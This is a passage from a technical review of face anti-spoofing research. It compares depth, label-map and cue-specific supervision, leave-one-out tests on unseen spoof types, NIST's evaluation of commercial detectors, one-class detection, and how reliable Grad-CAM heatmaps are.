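| Depth and pulse, no registration layer | 39.4 | 42.9 | 67.5 | 87.5 |
| Full model | 45.8 | 47.9 | 81.0 | 94.2 |

Each column fixes the false detection rate, so a badly placed threshold can't explain the differences. The depth target clearly helped, most of all at the strictest settings. At 10% false detections, it beat binary supervision by only about seven percentage points, and the version with both targets but no registration layer did worse than the binary one.

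If a false detection means a live face classified as a spoof, 1% of the 120 live videos in this test set is about one video. One or two unusual live videos could therefore have changed the figures in the 1% column considerably.

The full model also transferred fairly well in larger tests. After training on 80 people from SiW, it had ACERs between 10.0% and 14.1% on the four OULU-NPU protocols. Its average would have placed sixth among the 15 entries in the 2017 competition, even though those entrants had trained on OULU-NPU. When trained on either CASIA-FASD or Replay-Attack and tested on the other, it had HTERs of 27.6% and 28.4%, lower than those of the hand-made colour-texture method mentioned earlier. But that method also did clearly better than chance using ordinary live/spoof labels.

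None of these tests shows that the binary version relied on bezels. Liu and colleagues did not check whether its decisions changed when bezels were removed from the test images or added to live ones. Besides having a different kind of target, the binary version had extra pooling and fully connected layers, and it learned from one target value per image instead of 1,024.

That last difference could explain much of the gain. Each cell of a depth map depends mainly on the part of the image around it. If a screen frame lies outside that area, the network needs evidence from the skin to predict the cell correctly. The target outside the face is zero for live images too, so recognising a frame doesn't reduce the error there. But a map without depth information could have the same effect.

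### What the depth target contains

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their target is a "pseudo-depth" that differs from a conventional depth map. *More than just an auxiliary loss* (2021) uses the same term because these maps don't represent the scene as a depth camera would measure it. The program that fits the face model would also find a nose and cheeks in a printed portrait, so the spoof maps are flat only because the researchers set them to zero.

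The loss shows what this means for training. Suppose a network can fit a face shape S to any picture, live or spoof, and multiplies it by a number q between 0 and 1. Its loss is then

- (1 − q)² ‖S‖₁² for a live face
- q² ‖S‖₁² for a spoof

The best answer is q = 1 for every live face and q = 0 for every spoof, so the network is still solving the original live/spoof problem. The face shape only changes how much each image counts. The network can predict q from moiré, a colour shift or even a pin above the photo, as long as it can use that cue when it fills in the cells of the face. The depth target makes some shortcuts harder to use, but it doesn't require the network to measure depth.

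The errors also suggest that the model doesn't measure depth. A screen is as flat as a sheet of paper, so a model that measured depth should handle a switch between them easily. Yet on SiW, the model's ACER was 8.31% when it was trained on prints and tested on replays, or the reverse, compared with 0.57% when only the display was new. Liu and colleagues also examined 31 errors on OULU-NPU's Protocol II. The depth map alone would have misclassified 29 of them, and the pulse signal alone 13.

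An all-zero depth map is the wrong target for a mask, because a mask has real relief. A network that actually measured depth would tend to accept the mask as a live face.

### Depth maps and plain label maps

If depth maps help mainly because the network has to judge each part of the face, a map that repeats the live/spoof label in every cell should work about as well. *Partial Attack Supervision and Regional Weighted Inference* (2021) describes DeepPixBiS, by George and Marcel, which uses such a map, a 14 by 14 grid filled with ones for a live face and zeros for an attack. According to *Deep Learning meets Liveness Detection* (2021), SAPLC is based on the hypothesis that depth maps are unnecessary and that local labels are more useful. *Face Anti-Spoofing Via Disentangled Representation Learning* (2020) adds a map of skin texture to the depth map, again with zeros for every spoof.

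The most direct comparison is in *Revisiting Pixel-Wise Supervision for Face Anti-Spoofing*, where Yu, Li and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and CDCN, an anti-spoofing network that responds to differences between neighbouring pixels. The table gives ACERs, in per cent, on Protocol IV of OULU-NPU, with the spread across its six phones.

| Network | Target | ACER |
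|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | One live/spoof label | 7.1 ± 3.4 |
| ResNet-50 | Depth map | 9.8 ± 5.1 |
| ResNet-50 | Label map | 6.3 ± 3.7 |
| ResNet-50 | Map that also names the attack | 6.7 ± 2.5 |
| ResNet-50 | Label maps at four sizes | 4.4 ± 2.7 |
| CDCN | Label map | 7.5 ± 4.7 |
| CDCN | Depth map | 6.9 ± 2.9 |
| CDCN | Depth maps at two sizes | 4.8 ± 1.8 |

In ResNet-50, the depth map gave a worse result than any other target, including the single label. Yu and colleagues suggest that fine depth guidance conflicts with the broader features such networks learn. In CDCN, the depth map did slightly better than the label map, but a difference of 0.6 points means little on this protocol's small test sets. Training the networks to predict maps at several sizes helped both more than replacing a label map with a depth map.

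The choice of network can matter even more. DeepPixBiS also learns from a label map, but its ACER on Protocol IV is 25.0%, about four times that of ResNet-50 with a label map. Liu and colleagues' depth-and-pulse model does better than DeepPixBiS on Protocol IV, with 9.5%, but worse on Protocol I, with 1.6% against 0.4%. Comparing two complete systems therefore gives little evidence about which target is better.

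A second study from the same group, *Face Anti-Spoofing with Human Material Perception* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2020), combined the targets. With depth alone, the network had an ACER of 4.1% on Protocol I. Adding a reflection map lowered it to 2.8%, adding a label map lowered it to 2.3%, and adding both lowered it to 1.8%. The label map contains no physical information, yet it helped at least as much as the reflection map. This again suggests that part of the benefit comes from making local predictions, whatever the map represents.

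### Teaching moiré, reflections and edges

In *Learning Multiple Explainable and Generalizable Cues for Face Anti-spoofing*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues set out to teach a network four cues that people use to spot a fake: moiré, reflections, the boundary of the paper or screen, and the lack of facial depth. They built on BASN (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2019), a network that already predicts depth and reflection maps.

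The training images had no labels for moiré or boundaries, so the team generated those maps automatically. For moiré, they added artificial interference stripes to clean pictures and used the resulting pairs of pictures and known stripe patterns to train a separate network that extracts moiré. This network removes the moiré with existing software, takes the difference between the original and the cleaned picture, and refines it. The team ran it on real replay attacks to produce the target maps. Live faces get an empty map, and spoofs other than replays don't contribute to this part of the training.

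For boundaries, they pasted the face from a spoof image over the face in a live image. This gave them the exact border of the pasted area, so the target map is one inside the border and zero outside. They left the original spoofs out of the boundary loss because the true borders in those images are unknown. They also enlarged the face crops so that borders would be visible.

The live/spoof label remains in the total loss:

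L = 10 L_label + 0.1 (L_depth + L_reflection + L_moiré + L_boundary)

Bian and colleagues cross-tested the network between CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack. The table gives HTERs in per cent, with three other systems for comparison. One of them, FAS-TD, predicts depth from several frames. It was introduced in *Exploiting temporal and depth information for multi-frame face anti-spoofing* (2018), and its figures here come from the material-perception study.

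| Version or system | CASIA-FASD to Replay-Attack | Replay-Attack to CASIA-FASD |
|---|---|---|
| All four maps | 20.2 | 27.9 |
| Without moiré | 29.0 | 34.1 |
| Without reflection | 25.7 | 35.2 |
| Without boundary | 23.7 | 37.2 |
| Moiré from artificial stripes only | 27.9 | 39.6 |
| Moiré from removal software only | 30.8 | 39.8 |
| BASN (depth and reflection) | 23.6 | 29.9 |
| Liu and colleagues (depth and pulse) | 27.6 | 28.4 |
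| FAS-TD (depth, several frames) | 17.5 | 24.0 |

Removing any one of the three cues raised the error in both directions. Removing the boundary map did much more harm in the test on CASIA-FASD, which makes sense because photo edges are often visible in that dataset but not in Replay-Attack. The network must have learned about edges for that test from the pasted images.

The moiré result is harder to explain. Removing the moiré map does the most harm on Replay-Attack, and Bian and colleagues conclude that moiré is the most robust cue for that dataset. But the frequency-based detector of Garcia and de Queiroz caught none of the attack frames it examined there. A trained network may detect fainter patterns than that detector can. The moiré maps may also contain other traces of a screen, such as blur or altered colours, in which case the map's name doesn't accurately describe what the network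 learned.

The quality of the maps also matters. The two simpler ways of making moiré maps gave higher error than using no moiré map in three of the four tests. Bian and colleagues found that the removal software also removes some of the picture's content, so the network partly learns the wrong thing from the resulting map.

A comparison with BASN makes each cue's contribution less clear. The version without moiré still has depth, reflection and boundary maps, one more than BASN, yet its errors are about four to five points higher than BASN's. The version without the boundary map does no better than BASN in one direction and much worse in the other. On these figures, adding either new cue alone doesn't help and usually increases errors, while adding both reduces them. The wider crops, the different way of combining features or ordinary variation between training runs could also be responsible,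 and the table gives only one figure per version. No version omits depth or uses only the live/spoof label, so the experiment can't show whether either target is needed.

FAS-TD had the lowest average error in the table without learning moiré or boundaries, possibly because it uses several frames. When a head turns, the nose moves differently from the ears, which gives some evidence of real depth that a single frame doesn't provide.

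### Why a suspect cue can help

Liu and colleagues gave the screen bezel as an example of a cue that makes networks generalise badly, but Bian and colleagues taught their network to find the same kind of border and reported better generalisation. Both can be true, because how a network learns a cue affects what it does when the cue is missing.

Separate maps counter gradient starvation because they leave some error to learn from after the classifier has found an easy cue. Suppose a network has not learned moiré and is wrong by 0.5 in each of the map's 1,024 cells. With Bian and colleagues' weights, the moiré term of the loss is 0.1 × 1,024 × 0.25 = 25.6. A classifier that assigns equal probability to both labels adds 10 × 0.69 = 6.9. If it then learns to recognise borders and assigns the correct label a probability of 0.98, its term falls to 0.2, but the moiré term is still 25.6. The network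 has to keep learning moiré even though it no longer needs it to classify the training images.

The pasted images also weaken the connection between a border and the filming location. The same live background can appear with and without a spoof, so a particular wall or stand is a less reliable cue. However, the pasting software may leave a seam that a real photo doesn't have, which creates a new accidental cue. The lower error on CASIA-FASD suggests that the network learned more than this seam.

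These safeguards are incomplete because the final classifier still learns from live/spoof labels and can treat the absence of all four cues as evidence of a live face. The test was also favourable because CASIA-FASD and Replay-Attack contain only prints and replays. Cues to flat paper and screens were therefore likely to remain useful, but they would not be useful against worn masks.

### Auxiliary supervision in 2025 and 2026

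Some systems now routinely use depth maps. *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization* (2025) tests a general training method on MCIO and adds depth targets because earlier methods did. The targets come from PRNet, a program that estimates the 3D shape of a face from one picture. Including them keeps the comparison with those methods fair, but it can't show how much the depth maps contribute.

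Huang, Chong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Learnable Descriptive Convolutional Vision Transformer for Face Anti-Spoofing*, train a second network on the ordinary live/spoof task and use its Grad-CAM heatmaps as targets for the main network. One map shows the regions that indicate a live face and is zero for spoofs, while the other shows the regions that indicate a spoof and is zero for live faces. These maps replace Liu and colleagues' targets, depth and pulse signals. Huang, Chong and colleagues argue that depth is ineffective against 3D masks and that pulse signals are too sensitive to the surroundings to be reliable in a new domain.

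These targets also work for masks, but they bring back the risk of shortcuts because the second network learns from binary labels. If it relies on a pin or a screen frame, its heatmap will highlight that object and train the main network to focus on it. Huang and colleagues report that the live maps mostly cover the face, which is some evidence against background shortcuts but doesn't rule out a shortcut within the face.

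Huang and colleagues' second training strategy combines parts of a live picture and a spoof picture. The target maps record which picture each part came from, information that the labels alone don't contain. This addresses a weakness of plain label maps, which mark the whole face as fake even when an attack covers only the eyes. They report better results than earlier methods with these two strategies and a third that brings the features of different datasets closer together.

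*From Intuition to Investigation* (2026) supplies the cues at test time instead. Its language model can call one tool that describes texture and another that searches for periodic patterns such as moiré. In one mask example, the frequency tool finds no strong evidence, but the model still classifies the face as a spoof because of its shape and texture, so in that case it doesn't treat missing moiré as proof of a live face. In another example, the tool finds clear periodic patterns in a replay of a man in a striped shirt. The model attributes them to the screen, although the shirt could also produce a regular pattern if it is visible in the crop.

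## Attack types left out of training

A network learns more cues from moiré, reflection and boundary maps, but most of them come from paper and screens. Researchers use a leave-one-out test to measure how well a detector works on an attack that lacks these cues. They remove one type of attack from the training data, then test the detector on that type and on new live faces.

An attack type can be left out of training without changing the cameras, rooms or lighting. If a detector relies on moiré, leaving out paper masks should raise its APCER but hardly change its BPCER, because live faces look the same. A detector that relies on a liveness cue should keep both rates low, as long as the new attack also lacks that cue. Changing the dataset distinguishes these two detectors less well, because a new camera may weaken the moiré, the liveness cue or both.

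A low error on a left-out attack is harder to interpret than a high one. The training data may still contain a similar attack, as with the two laptop screens in ROSE-Youtu. The left-out attack may also share an accidental cue with the training attacks, such as the room, and a detector that relies on that cue can achieve a low error without having learned anything about faces.

*On the Effectiveness of Vision Transformers for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (2020) describes a protocol for HQ-WMCA, a dataset of flat, three-dimensional and partial attacks. The protocol removes the chosen attack from both the training and development sets, so researchers can't use examples of it to set the decision threshold.

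### A new screen and a new class of attack

SiW has two print videos and four replay videos for each person. Two of its test protocols differ mainly in how much the test attacks differ from the training attacks. In Protocol 2, a detector is trained on replays from three of the four displays and tested on replays from the fourth. In Protocol 3, it is trained on prints and tested on replays, or the reverse. Both protocols use 90 people for training and the other 75 for testing.

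The 2018 depth-and-pulse model's ACER was almost 15 times as high on Protocol 3 as on Protocol 2. The table compares the model with three later detectors, using ACERs in per cent from *Learning Generalized Spoof Cues for Face Anti-spoofing* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2020).

| Detector | New screen | New class of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and pulse (2018) | 0.57 | 8.31 |
| STASN | 0.28 | 12.10 |
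| Meta-FAS-DR | 0.29 | 7.66 |
| Feng and colleagues | 0.00 | 1.19 |

STASN did better than the 2018 model on a new screen but worse on a new class of attack, so success on a new screen is weak evidence that a model will pass the harder test of a new attack class.

The 2018 model's 8.31% error averages two quite different results. Liu and colleagues report a spread of 3.81 percentage points, which means the error was about 5% in one direction and 11% or 12% in the other. They don't say which direction was harder. Their APCER and BPCER are equal on every SiW protocol, which suggests they set the threshold where the two rates met on the test data. If so, a badly placed threshold can't explain the rise, and a threshold fixed beforehand would probably have given a higher error.

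Still, 8.31% is far below the roughly 50% that a detector relying only on moiré would have on prints, so the 2018 model must have learned something that prints and replays share. This could be blur or altered colour from photographing a face twice, or an accidental difference between the live and spoof recordings.

### Thirteen attacks, each left out in turn

Prints and replays are similar attacks, since both show a flat picture. *Deep Tree Learning for Zero-shot Face Anti-Spoofing* (Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues, 2019) widened the test to 13 attack types with a new dataset, SiW-M, which has 968 spoof videos and 660 live videos of 493 people. Besides print and replay, it covers five kinds of mask, three kinds of make-up and three partial attacks. In each of the 13 rounds, a detector trains on 12 attack types and 80% of the live videos, and is tested on the remaining type and the other 20%.

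Their own detector is a tree of small networks. At each branch, it computes

φ(x) = (x − μ) · v

where x is a list of features from the picture, μ is their average and v is the direction in which the training spoofs differ most. A picture with a negative result goes left and any other goes right. After three branches it reaches one of eight end points, each with a classifier trained on its own group of spoofs. The hope is that an unfamiliar attack will arrive among the known attacks that it most resembles.

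The table compares this network with the 2018 model, which the team trained on the same data. All figures are percentages, and the rows are ordered from the highest to the lowest ACER of the tree network. In the published table, the BPCERs for obfuscation make-up and mannequin heads don't match the ACERs beside them. They match if the two BPCERs are swapped, so they are swapped here.

| Attack left out | 2018 model, ACER | 2018 model, EER | Tree, APCER | Tree, BPCER | Tree, ACER | Tree, EER |
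|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation make-up | 55.8 | 72.3 | 73.2 | 23.0 | 48.1 | 50.2 |
| Transparent mask | 52.1 | 24.6 | 58.6 | 13.4 | 36.0 | 26.5 |
| Paper glasses (partial) | 40.5 | 18.6 | 17.0 | 22.6 | 19.8 | 20.5 |
| Funny eye (partial) | 49.0 | 21.4 | 17.0 | 21.5 | 19.3 | 19.8 |
| Silicone mask | 14.9 | 12.4 | 24.5 | 12.8 | 18.7 | 18.6 |
| Half mask | 19.3 | 11.6 | 0.7 | 29.3 | 15.0 | 14.4 |
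| Cosmetic make-up | 11.7 | 9.4 | 12.4 | 16.0 | 14.2 | 13.2 |
| Impersonation make-up | 13.7 | 10.1 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 11.4 | 10.1 |
| Replay | 16.8 | 14.0 | 1.0 | 18.6 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| Partial paper | 5.3 | 4.0 | 0.2 | 16.8 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| Mannequin head | 12.8 | 10.0 | 3.8 | 11.5 | 7.7 | 9.6 |
| Print | 6.9 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 11.9 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Paper mask | 8.0 | 7.8 | 0.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 |
| Average | 23.6 | 17.0 | 17.1 | 16.6 | 16.8 | 16.1 |

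Both networks did worst on obfuscation make-up, which hides the wearer's identity. The tree did no better than chance, and the 2018 model's EER of 72.3% means it tended to score these faces as more live than ordinary live faces. These results are weak evidence of a shortcut, because the person under the make-up is alive, with a real three-dimensional face and a pulse. Even a detector with a perfect liveness cue would accept the attack.

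The 2018 model's errors on transparent masks and the two partial attacks on the eyes look like a different kind of failure, because its scores still separated most of these spoofs from live faces but the threshold was in the wrong place. The model accepted 97.8% of the transparent masks, 91.8% of the funny-eye attacks and 72.2% of the paper glasses, results that Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues call total failures. Its EERs on the same attacks were only 24.6%, 21.4% and 18.6%.

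The same distinction applies to the tree, which cut the average ACER from 23.6% to 16.8% but the average EER only from 17.0% to 16.1%. It also rejected nearly twice as many live faces as the 2018 model (16.6% against 8.9%). Most of its advantage therefore lies in where the scores fall relative to the threshold. Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues prefer ACER for this test because nobody has examples of an unknown attack with which to adjust a threshold. That argument is fair for a system in use, but EER is the better guide to whether a cue carried over to the unseen attack.

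The choice of data also affects the comparison. The team kept print and replay videos that had fooled an earlier version of the 2018 model, and looked for live videos that the same model had wrongly rejected. The impersonation make-up videos came from YouTube at a lower resolution than the rest, so a detector could recognise some of them by their video quality. The team also used the funny-eye round to choose how the tree would combine its outputs, so the funny-eye attack was not entirely new to the tree's designers.

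That round gives some evidence that different spoofs need different rules. Sending each picture to a random end point raised the ACER from 19.3% to 26.6%. Sending every picture to the same end point gave an average ACER of 34.7%, and the APCER varied widely with the end point chosen.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Academic tests mostly compare research prototypes, but *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, by Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) for NIST, covers 82 algorithms that 45 developers submitted in early 2023. The test used about 21,000 pictures of live people and 20,000 pictures of attacks of nine types. The report names only the attack types that several developers' algorithms detected well and identifies the others by number.

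NIST did not tell developers which attacks it would use, but all of them were publicly known, so developers could have trained on them. This was therefore not a leave-one-out test. The results show how much a detector's accuracy varies between attack types, but high errors on one type don't prove that the developers never trained on it.

The next table gives the percentage of impersonation attacks that each of four algorithms missed at a threshold where it rejected 1% of live faces. The four include the best performer in every row. A ≥ sign means that the algorithm placed below tenth, and the figure beside it is the tenth-best error. The last column shows the result when NIST added the scores of all four.

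| Attack | Pictures | cyberlink-002 | idrnd-001 | kakao-001 | stcon-001 | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1,119 | 18 | 10 | 7 | 13 | 0.4 |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 1 | 2 | ≥6 | 0 | 0 |
| Type 4 | 619 | 13 | 42 | ≥59 | 19 | 10 |
| Type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2 | 42 | 6 | ≥42 | 0.6 |
| Print or replay | 1,417 | ≥0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | ≥0.8 | 0 |
| Print or replay, zoomed in | 1,417 | ≥6 | 0.5 | 3.1 | 6 | 0 |

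No algorithm did well on every attack type. idrnd-001 missed none of the ordinary print and replay attacks, but it missed 42% of Type 4 and Type 7 attacks. The best algorithm on Type 4 missed 13% of those attacks. Catching 99% of them would have meant rejecting at least 20% of live faces. More than half of the 82 algorithms missed about 90% or more of the Type 1 attacks.

The four algorithms seem to rely on partly different cues. On Type 1, the best of them missed 7% alone, while the combination missed 0.4%. Ngan and colleagues chose the four after seeing how well they did on these pictures, so the combination might do somewhat worse on new ones.

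Some developers also submitted a function for evasion, where a person only wants to avoid recognition. NIST ran both functions on the same silicone-mask pictures, and cyberlink-002 missed 1% with its impersonation function and 60% with its evasion function. On Type 4 attacks, it missed 13% and 63%, respectively. The camera and lighting were identical, so the difference must come from the functions. Ngan and colleagues take such gaps as evidence that developers may be targeting specific types of attack.

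The zoomed pictures show prints and replays with the frame and the person's hands out of view. The detector alice-001 missed none of the attacks when the frame and hands were visible, but at least 6% when they weren't. Ngan and colleagues report that zooming in raised the error for all algorithms, although in their evasion results the misses of facedirect-002 fell from 47% to 30%. The general rise would be expected if detectors use the surroundings of a face, a cue discussed earlier. But zooming in also changes the size of the face in the picture, which could affect texture cues too.

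### Learning from live faces alone

Nobody can collect examples of every future attack. One-class detection, also called anomaly detection, avoids the need for them by training only on live faces, which are easy to find, and flagging whatever deviates from them. Arashloo and Kittler (2018), in *Client-Specific Anomaly Detection for Face Presentation Attack Detection*, argue that these methods are better suited to detecting completely new attacks.

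In one common version, a network φ turns each picture x into a list of numbers. Training brings the N live faces as close as possible to a fixed centre c by minimising

(1/N) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ) − c‖²

The distance ‖φ(x) − c‖ is then the spoof score. Another version trains an autoencoder on live faces and flags faces it reproduces badly, as in the skin-tone test described earlier. *Use of in-the-wild images for anomaly detection in face anti-spoofing* (2020) points out that this needs only ordinary photographs of faces, so researchers can train on much larger and more varied collections than the anti-spoofing datasets.

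An invented example shows the strength and the weakness of training only on live faces. Suppose a network describes each face by two numbers. The first changes with the material in front of the camera, and the second changes with the camera. Live faces in the training data lie at (0, 0) and prints at (3, 0). A detector trained only on live faces rejects anything more than 2 units from them. A detector trained on both live faces and prints rejects anything whose first number is above 1.5.

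| Face | Position | Distance from live faces | Live-only detector | Two-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, old camera | (0, 0) | 0 | accepts | accepts |
| Print, old camera | (3, 0) | 3 | rejects | rejects |
| Mask, old camera | (−3, 0) | 3 | rejects | accepts |
| Live, new camera | (0, 4) | 4 | rejects | accepts |
| Print, new camera | (3, 4) | 5 | rejects | rejects |

The live-only detector catches the mask, which differs from a live face in the opposite direction from a print. It also rejects every live person who uses the new camera, because without spoofs in its training data it can't learn that only the first number matters. Raising its threshold to 4.5 would help if everyone used the new camera. When both cameras are in use, no threshold works, because live faces from the new camera are farther from the live training faces than prints from the old camera are.

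*Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing* (2024) argues that live-only methods in general easily mistake a change of device or surroundings for an attack. The HTERs in the in-the-wild study showed that it was hard to choose a threshold for an unfamiliar dataset. In the skin-tone test, however, HTERs on SiW were only two to five percentage points higher after training on Replay-Attack than after training on SiW, though they were already high when training and testing both used SiW.

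One-class detectors, which train only on live faces, have had mixed results on new attacks. Arashloo and Kittler cite earlier tests in which one-class detectors sometimes matched two-class detectors, which also train on spoofs. *Deep Learning meets Liveness Detection*, a review, finds that one-class training often gives worse results.

In the comparison by Liu, Stehouwer and colleagues, a one-class classifier also did worse on attacks missing from training than a two-class classifier of the same family. Its mean AUC was 0.787, against 0.886 for the two-class classifier, across nine kinds of print and replay attacks from CASIA-FASD, Replay-Attack and MSU-MFSD. It did better on only two of the nine, warped photos in CASIA-FASD (0.959 against 0.845) and prints in MSU-MFSD (0.648 against 0.477). Those were the two attacks the two-class classifier handled worst, which is where a method trained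 without attack examples ought to help. The classifiers used different texture features, so the comparison isn't exact.

One possible remedy is to narrow what counts as "normal". Arashloo and Kittler fit the detector to each enrolled user, and Feng and colleagues report that this improved performance significantly. The method may suit phones well, because the same camera takes the owner's enrolment pictures and later ones.

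*Anomaly Detection-Based Unknown Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2020) instead generates artificial negative examples in the network's feature space and trains the network to separate live faces from them, so training needs no real spoofs. It reports better results than earlier methods on four datasets.

### Using spoofs without saying what they look like

Other systems train on real spoofs but avoid treating them as a single class. Yu and colleagues' survey describes a method by George and Marcel that pulls the features of live faces together and pushes attacks away from them, without requiring the attacks to resemble each other. It then fits a statistical model to the live faces alone.

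Feng and colleagues, whose method had the lowest errors on SiW in the earlier table, apply the same idea to a map of spoof cues that their network produces for each picture. The target is zero everywhere for a live face, and there is no target for a spoof. On its own, this rule would allow the network to output zero for every picture. To prevent that, the loss also includes a triplet loss, which separates live and spoof features, and the loss of an ordinary live/spoof classifier that receives the picture with the map added to it.

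To test whether the missing target mattered, the team trained a version that had to output a map of ones for spoofs. On Protocol I of OULU-NPU, the ACER rose from 0.4% to 1.7%. The APCER was the same in both versions, while the BPCER rose from zero to 2.5%, or three of 120 live videos. Protocol I also has no new kind of attack, so the result is little evidence that leaving the spoof map without a target helps against unseen attacks.

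Image resolution made a larger difference. The network trains on patches cut from the face at full resolution, and using whole faces shrunk to the patch size instead raised the ACER on this protocol to 2.7%. Finer texture may therefore explain part of the network's low ACER of 1.19% on SiW's Protocol 3.

This detector handled a new class of attack better than a new dataset. After training on SiW, which contains both prints and replays, it still had ACERs between 6.5% and 11.4% on the four protocols of OULU-NPU. These were about three or four percentage points lower than the 2018 model's on each protocol. The gain was uneven between the older datasets. When the detector was trained on Replay-Attack and tested on CASIA-FASD, its HTER was 23.7%, almost five points below the 2018 model's. In the other direction it was 27.4%, nearly the same as the 2018 model's.

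Yu and colleagues also object that anomaly detection tends to separate live faces from spoofs less well than an ordinary live/spoof classifier when known and unknown attacks occur together. Real systems face this mixture, but the only attack in a leave-one-out test is the one left out of training, so the test can't measure the loss.

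## Heatmaps and tests that plant or remove a cue

Error rates on left-out attacks show which attacks a detector fails on, but not which cue it was using. To find the cue, researchers usually draw a heatmap of the image regions that influenced a decision. A stronger method is to change the cue and see whether the decision changes.

### How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

A convolutional network turns a picture into a stack of feature maps, small grids that record where each learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM normally uses the maps from the last convolutional layer. Shadman, Murshed and Hussain (2025), in *Explainable Face Presentation Attack Detection via Ensemble-CAM*, set out the calculation. Let A_k(i,j) be the value of map k at row i and column j, and let Y be the network's score for a class such as "spoof". The gradient ∂Y/∂A_k(i,j) measures how much the score would rise if that value rose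 slightly. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all Z cells of a map to get a single weight for it:

w_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂Y/∂A_k(i,j)

It then multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i,j) = max(0, Σ w_k·A_k(i,j))

Because Grad-CAM averages the gradient over each feature map, it can highlight areas the classifier doesn't use. Suppose a map has four cells, with a value of 4 on the forehead, 4 on the wall and 0 in the other two. The classifier uses only the forehead, so the gradient is 0.8 there and 0 elsewhere. The average gradient is 0.2, and Grad-CAM gives both the forehead and the wall a score of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. The variant HiResCAM multiplies each cell by its own gradient, which gives the forehead 3.2 and the wall 0.

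This also happens in trained networks. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, built a network that could not use the lower part of the image. The heatmaps still gave that part positive scores, and most CAM-based methods can produce the same error.

Even a correctly placed highlight doesn't show which cue the network used. A highlighted forehead could mean a reflection, printed texture or an odd colour. A pin appears in one spot, but moiré or blur may cover the whole face. If a network classifies a face as live because it detected no moiré, no region of the picture contains the evidence.

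### One live face, several heatmaps

In *Interpretable Biometrics*, Sequeira, Silva and colleagues (2020) examined how a detector's heatmaps change with the attacks in its training data. They used a small network with four convolutional layers, three pooling layers and three fully connected layers. It took 224-pixel-wide face crops from ROSE-Youtu as input. They used 7,396 frames of 15 people for training and validation, and 2,722 frames of the other five people for testing.

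In the One-Attack set-up, the network was trained and tested on live faces and a single attack type. The Unseen-Attack set-up was a leave-one-out test across the dataset's seven attack types. The table gives error rates in per cent, with APCER and BPCER at a threshold of 0.5.

| Attack tested | One-Attack EER | One-Attack APCER | One-Attack BPCER | Unseen-Attack EER | Unseen-Attack APCER | Unseen-Attack BPCER |
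|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Still print | 7.29 | 12.15 | 3.06 | 5.90 | 6.94 | 4.90 |
| 2. Moving print | 3.62 | 6.67 | 1.35 | 5.55 | 3.00 | 10.65 |
| 3. Lenovo screen | 2.79 | 8.37 | 0.12 | 10.38 | 26.29 | 4.28 |
| 4. Mac screen | 12.66 | 30.38 | 1.84 | 25.34 | 45.73 | 3.92 |
| 5. Paper mask | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.59 | 4.84 | 3.55 | 7.10 |
| 6. Paper mask | 4.46 | 5.10 | 1.10 | 10.19 | 12.74 | 7.71 |
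| 7. Paper mask, upper part cut | 0.73 | 5.23 | 0.00 | 15.49 | 34.31 | 7.71 |

Either mask 5 or mask 6 has openings for the eyes and mouth, but the team's two papers differ on which. The EER rose for every attack except the still print, probably because the network learned most of what it needed to detect still prints from the other paper attacks.

The heatmap for the same live face changed with the attacks used in training, even though the live training data stayed the same and the networks classified the example faces correctly. The change was largest between the network trained only on Lenovo screen attacks and the one trained on all the other attacks. Sequeira and colleagues call this a serious red flag, because a network should learn to recognise live faces from signs of life.

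The error rates also changed, with a higher BPCER in the Unseen-Attack set-up in all seven rows, although the live test faces were the same. A simpler cause may be the balance of the training data. A One-Attack network was trained on more than twice as many live frames as attack frames, and an Unseen-Attack network on the reverse, which would make the Unseen-Attack network more likely to classify a face as a spoof at a fixed threshold.

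In another test, the team moved one person from the training set to the test set. The heatmaps for correct decisions hardly changed. When a network misclassified a print of that person as live, its heatmap resembled the one for a live face, with highlights around the mouth and the top of the head.

From these comparisons, they proposed four properties that the explanations of a sound detector should have:

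- The explanation of an image stays similar whether or not the image was in the training data.
- It stays similar whether or not the detector trained on that type of attack.
- Different images with the same predicted label have similar explanations.
- A person would probably use the same evidence to reach the same decision.

The second property is reasonable to require for live faces but doubtful for attacks, because it makes sense for a detector trained only on screens to rely on moiré and for one trained on paper to rely on other cues. The fourth measures whether an explanation seems sensible to a person. The pin in the earlier heatmap does, although it is an accidental cue.

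### Measuring the difference between explanations

The 2020 study compared its heatmaps by eye. Sequeira, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021), in *An exploratory study of interpretability for face presentation attack detection*, replaced this with a number. They multiplied each picture by its heatmap, which left the highlighted parts visible, and passed the result to FaceNet, a network trained to recognise faces. FaceNet's second-to-last layer describes the picture as a list of numbers, F. The difference between two explanations E₁ and E₂ of a picture I is the distance between the two lists:

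d = ‖F(I × E₁) − F(I × E₂)‖

For live faces, Sequeira and colleagues used only pictures that every network had classified correctly. The average distance between explanations was larger among One-Attack networks than among Unseen-Attack networks. For attacks, they compared each network's explanation with that of the One-Attack network trained on that attack. That explanation was farther, on average, from those of the other One-Attack networks than from those of the Unseen-Attack networks. They conclude that training on more attacks makes a detector more robust and better able to generalise.

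Overlap in the training data could produce the same result. Any two Unseen-Attack networks share five of their six attack types, while two One-Attack networks share none. In the comparison for attacks, every Unseen-Attack network had trained on the attack being compared, but none of the other One-Attack networks had. Networks with similar training data should produce similar heatmaps, whether or not they have learned good cues.

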